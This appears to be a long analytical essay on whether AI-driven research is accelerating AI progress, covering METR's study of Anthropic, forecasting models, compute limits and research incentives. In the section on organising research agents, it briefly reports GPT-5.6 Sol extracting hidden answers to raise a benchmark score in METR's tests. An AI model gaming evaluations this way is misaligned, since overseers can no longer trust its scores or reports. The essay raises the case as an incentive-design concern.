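If AI systems can do research, a laboratory can add researchers without hiring anyone. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research group, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI might be only in "double digits". A company with a system as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies of it. The copies would improve the system, the improved system would do better research, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last.

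This process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term only for the final stage, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says it has not yet reached that stage. But the loop begins much earlier, as soon as AI tools help human researchers build better AI tools.

### When the loop accelerates

Suppose that AGI would take another twenty years of research without help from AI. If AI makes the research go 1.7 times as fast and that speed-up stays constant, the work would take about twelve years. If the speed-up starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, it would take just over three. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast the speed-up is growing, which is much harder to measure than its present size.

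Steps that AI cannot shorten also matter more as everything else gets faster. If such steps make up five of the twenty years, the research takes about fourteen years with a constant speed-up and up to eight with the doubling speed-up.

Better AI researchers speed up progress, but each discovery may make the next one harder. In the research production function, λ describes how much extra research effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that every doubling in the efficiency of AI software also doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same chips. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

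A^(λ − β)

where A is the present level of efficiency. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Erdil and colleagues' estimates of the ratio of λ to β for other kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Their central estimate was 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.44 for computer vision, but neither rules out a ratio of exactly 1. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about thirteen years with the chess figures, because each would take about 6% longer than the one before. With the figures in the economic model GATE, each would take about 5% less time than the one before, and ten would take just under eight years.

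Neither case looks much like an explosion. But if λ were 1 and β were 0.5, each doubling would take 29% less time than the last, and according to the equation, infinitely many doublings would fit into three and a half years. Something would stop the process before then, most likely a shortage of computing power for experiments, which this calculation leaves out.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from a study inside Anthropic. A small team from METR carried it out from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

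Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7, and the figure rose to 1.9 with the newest models. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by a return to the usual pace, but the unreleased models make that much less plausible.

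METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The result also depends on the method used to analyse the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

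That lower figure may be a better guide to the date of AGI. Anthropic was behind for part of the earlier period, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the field as a whole. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look misleadingly fast by comparison. The index may also overstate the improvement in other work, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

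Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

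METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models. This independence is a reason to trust that METR reported its conclusions honestly. But it could still have misread the data, which were ambiguous, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret them.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said publicly that the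 August report had understated the speedup.

Whether the speedup from AI was slightly below or slightly above a factor of two mattered in practice. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

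### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR estimated, very tentatively, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October. If progress has doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the change, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast with causes that multiply, or 1.8 times as fast with causes that add. The AI Futures Project uses 1.7.

METR reached the 80% partly by ruling out other causes of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez adds that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of these would explain why it had lasted a year. However, METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

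This reasoning would be more convincing if outsiders could see it in full. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments, none of which counts as training compute, but it leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

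New methods can also speed up progress without any change in who does the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back results. By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, and people invented those. If Anthropic made a similar discovery in 2025 and took a year to exploit it, its scores could look much as they do now.

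Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure a few months earlier. METR called these estimates very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because individual employees' speedup is not the same as the company's.

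METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey of this kind. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can produce a much smaller one for the company. Someone who does half of a job 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed finishes the whole job only 1.85 times as fast. Diminishing returns reduce the effect further. With a λ of 0.4, researchers would have to become nearly four times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

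The amount of code that employees produce gives another estimate. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that this implies each researcher achieves more than twice as much. An argument of this kind might assume that research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of everything else. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, would then give 2.8 times the research.

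Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. This is doubtful, since AI systems can produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If the eightfold increase in code only tripled its total value, the same calculation would give 1.7. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusion.

So far, AI has contributed to the research almost entirely by working alongside people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that AI systems would soon contribute more by themselves. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

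Anthropic also classifies its research tasks by how much of the work its models do. It reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads. The share can also rise quickly at first because people hand over the easiest tasks before the hardest ones.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

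Five days after METR published its study, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. In the group's model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November had been less than 4%. All of the group's forecasters now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

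The forecasters also give chances of between 35% and 65% that AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would satisfy most definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who answered before METR's study, had forecast AGI for 2050.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods. "Research taste" is their term for skill at choosing which experiments to run.

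| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
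| Keep only those runs of the group's model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less convincing than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic and some use the self-reports that METR considers very weak. If Anthropic's recent progress has another cause, several of the dates will move later together.

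The last method has a further problem, because the forecasters kept a model that had given the present speed-up a very low probability and discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. In most of the remaining runs, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. AI models designed evaluations poorly in METR's November tests, which is evidence against this. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecasting model gave a later date.

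The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing the work down by much, although the group is calling for a pause.

Other analysts have also changed their minds. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He suspected that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Claude Mythos, but METR's finding about compute counts against this. By November, he was extrapolating from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research in mid-2027.

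### The length of real research tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these forecasts rest on the wrong kind of evidence. He cites OpenAI's and Google's published records of how AI systems performed on work given to them by the companies' own researchers. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the tools.

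He then used scores on the capabilities index to estimate the same models' task horizons on METR's benchmark. His estimates were 33 times as long as the work tasks in OpenAI's records (nearly nine hours compared with 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general skill, and an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times as fast. A task that METR would count as 160 minutes could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap unexplained. Real work also comes with unclear instructions and results that no program can grade.

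If both task horizons grew at the same rate, a thirty-three-fold gap would delay automation by only about twenty months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the two are growing at different rates. OpenAI's 80% task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, benchmarks will become less and less useful for forecasting how well AI systems can do research. But a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, and OpenAI changed its methodology between its September and November publications.

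OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, double the March figure, is more encouraging. Together with the 16-minute figure, it implies a 50% task horizon of a little over two hours. The agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones.

How useful it is to run an AI agent several times on the same task depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. If an agent has a 46% chance of success and makes four independent attempts, at least one will succeed 91% of the time. The laboratory can keep the attempt that works if a program can test each one, as it can when the task is to make code faster. But someone has to judge all four attempts if the task is to choose a research direction, and a model that misunderstands the problem will probably misunderstand it every time.

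Naam's evidence and METR's study are therefore compatible. Researchers could work much faster by handing over dozens of 16-minute tasks a day and checking the results, even though the AI systems cannot work unsupervised for an afternoon. But to replace the researchers, an AI system must be able to choose and finish long pieces of work. OpenAI's records give little reason to expect AI systems to do this in 2027, unless reliability starts to improve faster.

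### Compute for experiments

Even a perfect automated researcher would have to wait for experiments. A laboratory could copy the researcher a million times, but all the copies would share the same chips for their experiments, and running the copies would also require chips.

Economists describe this problem with an equation in which research needs both labour L and compute C. In a simple version, with the two equally important at the start, the amount of research is

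R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. The table shows how much extra labour increases research when compute stays the same, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

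| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI, using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they could examine how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute.

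Their answer depended on how they measured compute. When they counted all the compute available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, and a large supply of AI researchers could cause an explosion on existing chips. They then counted how many experiments that compute could run at close to the size of the largest current models. Those models had grown so quickly that cheaper computing had barely increased the number of large experiments per researcher. By this measure, the elasticity was close to zero, in which case extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

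The data cover too few companies and years to show which measure is right. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Sutskever's plan assumes they can, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that researchers who rely on small models would miss some important ideas.

Davidson argues that limited compute will not initially stop the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, and better researchers can choose more informative experiments and abandon the bad ones sooner. He also points out that as the largest models grew, laboratories could run fewer experiments on models of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

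His first two points are strong arguments for modest speed-ups, but a laboratory that cuts the computing power needed for each experiment to a tenth can still run only ten times as many. The historical point is weaker because, by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, some of the apparent improvement came from larger training runs. A loop limited to a fixed number of chips would lose that source of progress.

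METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that compute, data or a shortage of algorithmic improvements would prevent further progress within twelve months. But its view of them changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic's compute was also still growing during the study, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply. Compute seems more likely to limit a fiftyfold speed-up than a twofold one.

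### Organising many research agents

A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers would have to decide which of them could use the chips. Dean's Discovery Loop already runs more than a hundred automated loops for each employee, and nobody could carefully read that many proposals every day.

The agents could compete for compute much as scientists compete for grants. Each would describe an experiment, estimate how much compute it needs and predict the result. A panel of people or other agents would then award chip-hours. Agents that had often predicted correctly could receive more in the next round. Unlike a university, the laboratory could hold a new round every hour and see every failed experiment.

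It would make sense to give each idea only a little computing time at first. Suppose that 1,024 ideas each get one chip-hour. The better half then get two hours each, the better half of those get four, and so on until one idea remains. The ten rounds use 10,240 chip-hours in total. Giving every idea the 512 hours that the last two receive would take more than fifty times as many. Machine-learning researchers have long used a similar procedure, called successive halving, to choose settings for their models.

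The first round may eliminate an idea whose advantage appears only in a large model. A laboratory could set aside part of its compute for a few ideas that did poorly in small-scale tests but have a good theoretical argument behind them. Somebody would still have to judge which arguments are good, and METR's November tests suggest that current models are unreliable at this.

Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Ten thousand copies might all propose versions of one approach, and agents from the same model family would probably approve them if asked to judge. To reduce this risk, the laboratory could use models with different training, assign some agents to unpopular approaches, or give outside researchers a vote on part of the budget.

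The scoring rule also needs care, because agents will optimise whatever it rewards. If grants depend on a benchmark score, an agent may raise the score without improving the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden answers in METR's tests. The laboratory could repeat successful experiments on tests the agents had never seen, but this would use some of the compute the competition was meant to save.

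## How commercial and academic incentives steer research

People pursue work that earns a reward, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks this has slowed AI research. In June 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI, probably by five to ten years. In his view, OpenAI had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best work, and excitement over its language models had drawn almost everyone into the same kind of research.

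Secrecy slows all researchers down, whatever method they use, because they have to rediscover what others already know. When researchers crowd into a popular method, they speed up progress on that method and slow it on the rest, so crowding delays AGI only if the popular method turns out to be inadequate.

### Chollet's claim and the reply to it

Chollet recalled that laboratories still published all their leading results in 2020. He also said that the field had a thousand times fewer people in 2015 and 2016 but progressed faster because they were exploring more directions. Mike Knoop, who later founded Ndea with him, added that neither OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 nor Google's on Gemini gave technical details. Knoop said that open publication had produced the transformer, and that the industry was now betting that one laboratory would find the next breakthrough alone.

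OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish their code, and that it released its first language model freely. It released the second in stages because it feared that people would use more capable models for influence campaigns. Its 2023 GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy.

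OpenAI's defenders can reply that competition also brought in most of the money and compute. Nobody could have found out on 2016 budgets how much transformers would improve as they got larger. Some of the money has also gone to other approaches. Investors put about $1 billion into LeCun's world models in 2026, and they would have been very unlikely to do so before ChatGPT showed how much a successful AI company could be worth.

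A research area can receive more money even as its share of funding falls. If the field's funding grew tenfold while the share for unfashionable methods fell from 30% to 5%, those methods would have two thirds more money than before. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in theoretical work, which fell from 10% to 6% of papers at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 because empirical research expanded so quickly, not because theoretical research shrank. But a boom raises the price of chips and skilled staff, so a group with two thirds more money may still be able to do less research.

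In a March 2026 interview, Chollet said AGI could arrive as early as 2030, according to Summify's automated summary, *François Chollet*. He still wanted more investment in neglected methods such as genetic algorithms, which improve a program by repeated mutation and selection. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he said rapid gains on his new ARC-AGI-3 test would be real progress towards AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such gains within six months, so by his own standard, the research he had called an "off-ramp" from AGI has brought it closer.

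His two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If AGI arrives in 2030 and OpenAI delayed it by five to ten years, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025, which few people would believe. He gave the estimates almost two years apart and may no longer hold the earlier one. The five-to-ten-year figure is too rough to use in a forecast, but secrecy and crowding could still have delayed progress somewhat.

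### What secrecy costs

An invented example shows how secrecy could delay AGI by years. Suppose that AGI needs two more ideas, and that nobody can look for the second until they have the first. For each idea, researchers have 100 plausible candidates, of which one works. Five laboratories can each test four candidates a year.

| What the laboratories publish | Average time to find both ideas |
|---|---|
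| Successes and failures, so that nobody repeats a test | 5 years |
| Successes only | About 8 years |
| Nothing | About 13 years |

When laboratories hide their failures, they keep repeating one another's tests, which adds about three years. If they also hide their successes, each has to find both ideas for itself, which adds nearly five more.

In practice, successful ideas spread to rivals. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that gave comparable results. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers. If rivals usually need only about four months to work out a successful idea, the delay will be close to the figure in the middle row of the table.

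News of failed research spreads much less than news of successes. Chollet said that the big laboratories had tried his puzzles, done badly and published nothing, so other researchers could not learn what had failed. Open publication would solve only part of this problem, since university researchers also prefer to publish positive results.

The evidence that laboratories are publishing less is fairly good, though it covers a short period. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and finds 969 from Google DeepMind but only 62 from Anthropic. It also finds some evidence that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months. Google had published so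 much that its cutback probably hurt other researchers more than OpenAI's did. OpenAI may also have caused Google's cutback by releasing ChatGPT, which turned Google's research into a commercial race.

Companies also disclose less about the models they sell. Among the six companies scored every year in a transparency index (Stanford University, 2025), Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs, a smaller company, rose from fifth to first, so competition does not force every company to become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest systems.

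Counting papers can exaggerate the loss, because companies now announce much of their work in blog posts and technical reports. A newer count, described in an article reposted on the blog Roughly Daily, left these out. In that article, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that what matters is whether companies release enough code, data or models for others to check and extend their work. The count found that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones. American researchers can read those papers, which makes up for some of what American companies keep secret.

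### Whether the field has narrowed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) reviews several of economists' explanations for why researchers crowd into one approach. Researchers who maintain an alternative method can't capture most of the benefit if the popular one later fails, so each has a reason to leave that work to others. Competing companies also prefer research that brings quick returns, even when slower research would be worth more. Equipment can reinforce the choice. Chip makers developed graphics processors for video games, the chips happened to suit neural networks, and the resulting success led to more investment in data, software and chips of the same kind.

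Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI research had narrowed. They collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to sort the contents into about 550 topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were. Variety rose strongly after 2012 but levelled off from about 2017.

This supports Chollet's memory of 2015 and 2016 as an open-minded time, but not his view that OpenAI ended it single-handedly, because the levelling-off began three years before GPT-3 and more than five before ChatGPT. The data end in 2020, so they cannot show how far the boom in language models narrowed the field afterwards.

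The researchers compared companies with other institutions by drawing random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Papers with company authors were less varied on every measure. The difference was weaker when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of this analysis, but only five estimates were clearly different from zero. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. Moving research from companies to famous universities might therefore add little variety.

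Individual organisations also tended to cover slightly more topics over time, even as the field as a whole stopped becoming more varied. Klinger and colleagues suggest that organisations may have been expanding into the same topics.

The study's measure of variety counts many topics that have little to do with AGI. University researchers wrote relatively more about medical scans, epidemics and law, and companies more about advertising, recommendations and graphics chips. Another paper on medical scans makes the field more varied without giving it another route to AGI. But the study also found that companies wrote less about symbolic methods and other alternatives to deep learning, and Marcus and Chollet think AGI needs such alternatives.

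*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These figures show that a professor who disagreed with the companies' choice of research could seldom afford to test an alternative on a large model, though they do not prove that the companies chose worse research.

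### Longer funding and riskier research

The length of a grant affects which projects researchers start. Suppose a project will take nine years and produce nothing convincing until the end. If a funder reviews it every three years and renews half of all projects that have no results, only one in four such projects will reach the end. With a review every five years, half will. A sensible researcher on short grants will choose something that gives results in two or three years, even if it matters less.

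*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American biomedical researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses scientists and lets them decide what to study. It reviews them after five years, is lenient at the first review, and gives anyone it drops about two years to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, usually pays for a specified project for three to five years and is much less forgiving of failure.

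Economists compared changes in the work of 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with changes in the work of 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards but did not receive HHMI funding. They gave more weight to scientists in the comparison group whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI scientists. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and the number of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also moved into more new subjects and published more papers that attracted fewer citations than any they had written before their appointment. We would expect this increase in both successes and failures from people who had begun to take bigger risks.

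The study cannot show how much of this came from the longer horizon, because HHMI also gave its scientists more money, prestige and expert advice, and may have spotted promise that their earlier publications did not reveal. All the scientists were already among the best of their generation, so the same terms might do less for an average researcher.

The result applies to AI only by analogy, though the analogy is useful. A biologist with secure funding can often do the decisive experiment in her own laboratory, but an AI researcher with equally secure funding may be unable to test an unusual idea at scale without access to thousands of chips. Even HHMI's funding terms are shorter than some research programmes. Klinger and colleagues quote Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who hoped that his work would succeed as backpropagation had but thought it might take "another couple decades".

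### Stock-market listings

Companies that list their shares must report to investors every quarter, which may discourage long-term research, but listing also raises money for research. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Simply comparing listed companies with private ones would be misleading, because companies often list just after finishing their best work.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, comparing nearly 1,500 that went ahead with just over 300 that withdrew. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq share index fell in the two months after they filed. Such a fall has little to do with the quality of any one company's research, so Bernstein could use it to separate the effect of listing from the differences between companies.

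He found that listing on a stock exchange reduced the average number of citations to a company's new patents by about 40% over the next five years, while the number of patents hardly changed. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. But listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more patents from outside. Listing seems to have moved these companies from inventing things themselves towards buying other people's inventions.

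The estimate assumes that the two-month fall affected later research only by preventing the listing. It also applies to companies that were close to withdrawing, and companies that would have listed in any market may respond differently. Patents are a poor measure of AI research because laboratories keep many methods secret and publish others without patenting them.

Bernstein's results suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic might put less effort into long-term research and buy more start-ups if they go public. The change could be smaller than it was for the companies he studied, because competition already gives both laboratories short deadlines.

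Who controls the company also matters. Bernstein found that innovation quality declined less after a listing where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Google's founders similarly kept control after it listed in 2004, through shares with extra votes, and its researchers published the transformer 13 years later. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, and an independent trust can elect most of Anthropic's. Both arrangements might protect long-term research from impatient shareholders after a listing.

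Private investors can create odd incentives too. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that had generated $100 billion in profit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work did not extend to AGI, so such a threshold could create an incentive to delay declaring AGI or to define it vaguely. This would affect when a company announces AGI more than when it builds it.

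### Universities

University researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. Judging them by the number of papers favours dividing a result into three small articles over spending four years on a method that might fail. In the 1990s, Australia began to base some university funding partly on publication counts. The bibliometrician Linda Butler reported in 2003 that output had risen most in journals with relatively little influence. Later researchers disputed her reading and argued that quality had improved as well. The Australian case covers every subject, so it is weak evidence about AI.

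Benchmarks have a more direct effect on AI research. A new method that beats the record on a well-known test is easy to publish, while one that works in an unfamiliar way usually scores lower at first. Chollet said a benchmark becomes popular only when existing methods can already make some progress on it. After one group does well, others write papers that improve on its score. Few people worked on his puzzles in the early years because known techniques made almost no progress on them.

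Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this kind of problem a "goal lottery", in which luck or rewards lead a field to adopt a goal without good scientific or practical justification. They think the long neglect of neural networks was a similar mistake. They also doubt that Chollet's puzzles are a remedy, because laboratories and journalists now treat them as another record to beat. The laboratories' rapid gains on ARC-AGI-2, some of which probably came from practice on similar puzzles, support this criticism. But the puzzles also led people to try new methods, so a benchmark can encourage variety at first and discourage it once everyone knows how to score well.

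In June 2024, Chollet and Knoop tried to change the rewards by offering more than $1 million in prizes for progress on the puzzles, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%. To collect any of it, a team had to put its solution or paper in the public domain. The organisers planned to leave time between annual contests so that others could study the best entries. That year's highest-scoring team kept its method private and so gave up its claim to a prize, but the winning team scored almost as well and published everything. Prizes can evidently persuade some teams to publish, but not those that expect to earn more by keeping their ideas private.

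Many academics have left for companies. Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, and that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. In June 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, was still trying to persuade academics to stay in academia and publish openly, The Information reported.

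A researcher who moves to a company still contributes to AI, and may achieve much more with its compute. But the move now often keeps the researcher's ideas secret and leaves universities with fewer people to train the next generation. Economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students at universities that had lost AI professors to industry later founded fewer AI start-ups. This is direct evidence of harm, although it concerns new companies rather than scientific discoveries.

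### When crowding delays AGI

Hiding failures and writing papers to raise a publication count waste effort whichever methods researchers use. Short funding horizons, benchmarks and pressure from shareholders mostly move researchers towards methods that already work. Whether this shift brings AGI sooner depends on how likely those methods are to be enough to reach it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who divided their effort fairly evenly among approaches would reach AGI in 10 years if language models are enough, and in 15 years by another route if they are not. Suppose also that crowding into language models shortens the 10 years to 5 but lengthens the 15 to 25. If language models have a 90% chance of being enough, crowding brings AGI three and a half years sooner on average. If the chance is 50%, crowding delays AGI by two and a half years on average. At a chance of two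 thirds, crowding makes no difference to the average.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic would put the chance well above two thirds, while most respondents to the AAAI survey would put it well below. The two groups can therefore judge the same incentives differently, each correctly given its own estimate. Secrecy is harder to defend as a way to speed up research, although a company would have less reason to pay for research if it expected rivals to copy every discovery at once.

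Funders who are unsure which approach will lead to artificial general intelligence could hedge by moving a tenth of the resources for language models to other approaches. If returns diminish as Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess software, this would slow language model work by only about 4%, and might give the other approaches several times what they receive now.

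## How investment cycles and deliberate pauses move the date

Funders can back a second approach only while they have money to spend, and funding for AI has collapsed before, in the periods known as AI winters. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted some of their work for safety reasons. Companies build fewer data centres when funding falls, although researchers can keep working. Construction continues while a laboratory pauses training, so the laboratory may have more compute when it resumes.

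### The earlier winters

AI is usually said to have had two winters, the first in the 1970s and the second from the late 1980s. Two official reports supposedly caused the first. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, examined machine translation, on which the government had spent about $20 million. It found that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost about twice as much. Federal agencies then largely stopped paying for the work. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but not of attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. He objected partly because the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the size of the problem, so methods that work on toy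 examples fail on real ones. The council afterwards concentrated its support on a few universities.

Both reports did real damage, but it was limited to machine translation in ALPAC's case and to Britain in Lighthill's. American defence money for AI also became harder to get in the early 1970s, partly because Congress wanted military research to have a direct military purpose. The historian Thomas Haigh nevertheless argued in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the field as a whole kept growing through the decade. *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025), a chapter of the AAAI panel's report, quotes his view that the "real AI Winter" came in the late 1980s, after a bubble of hype burst.

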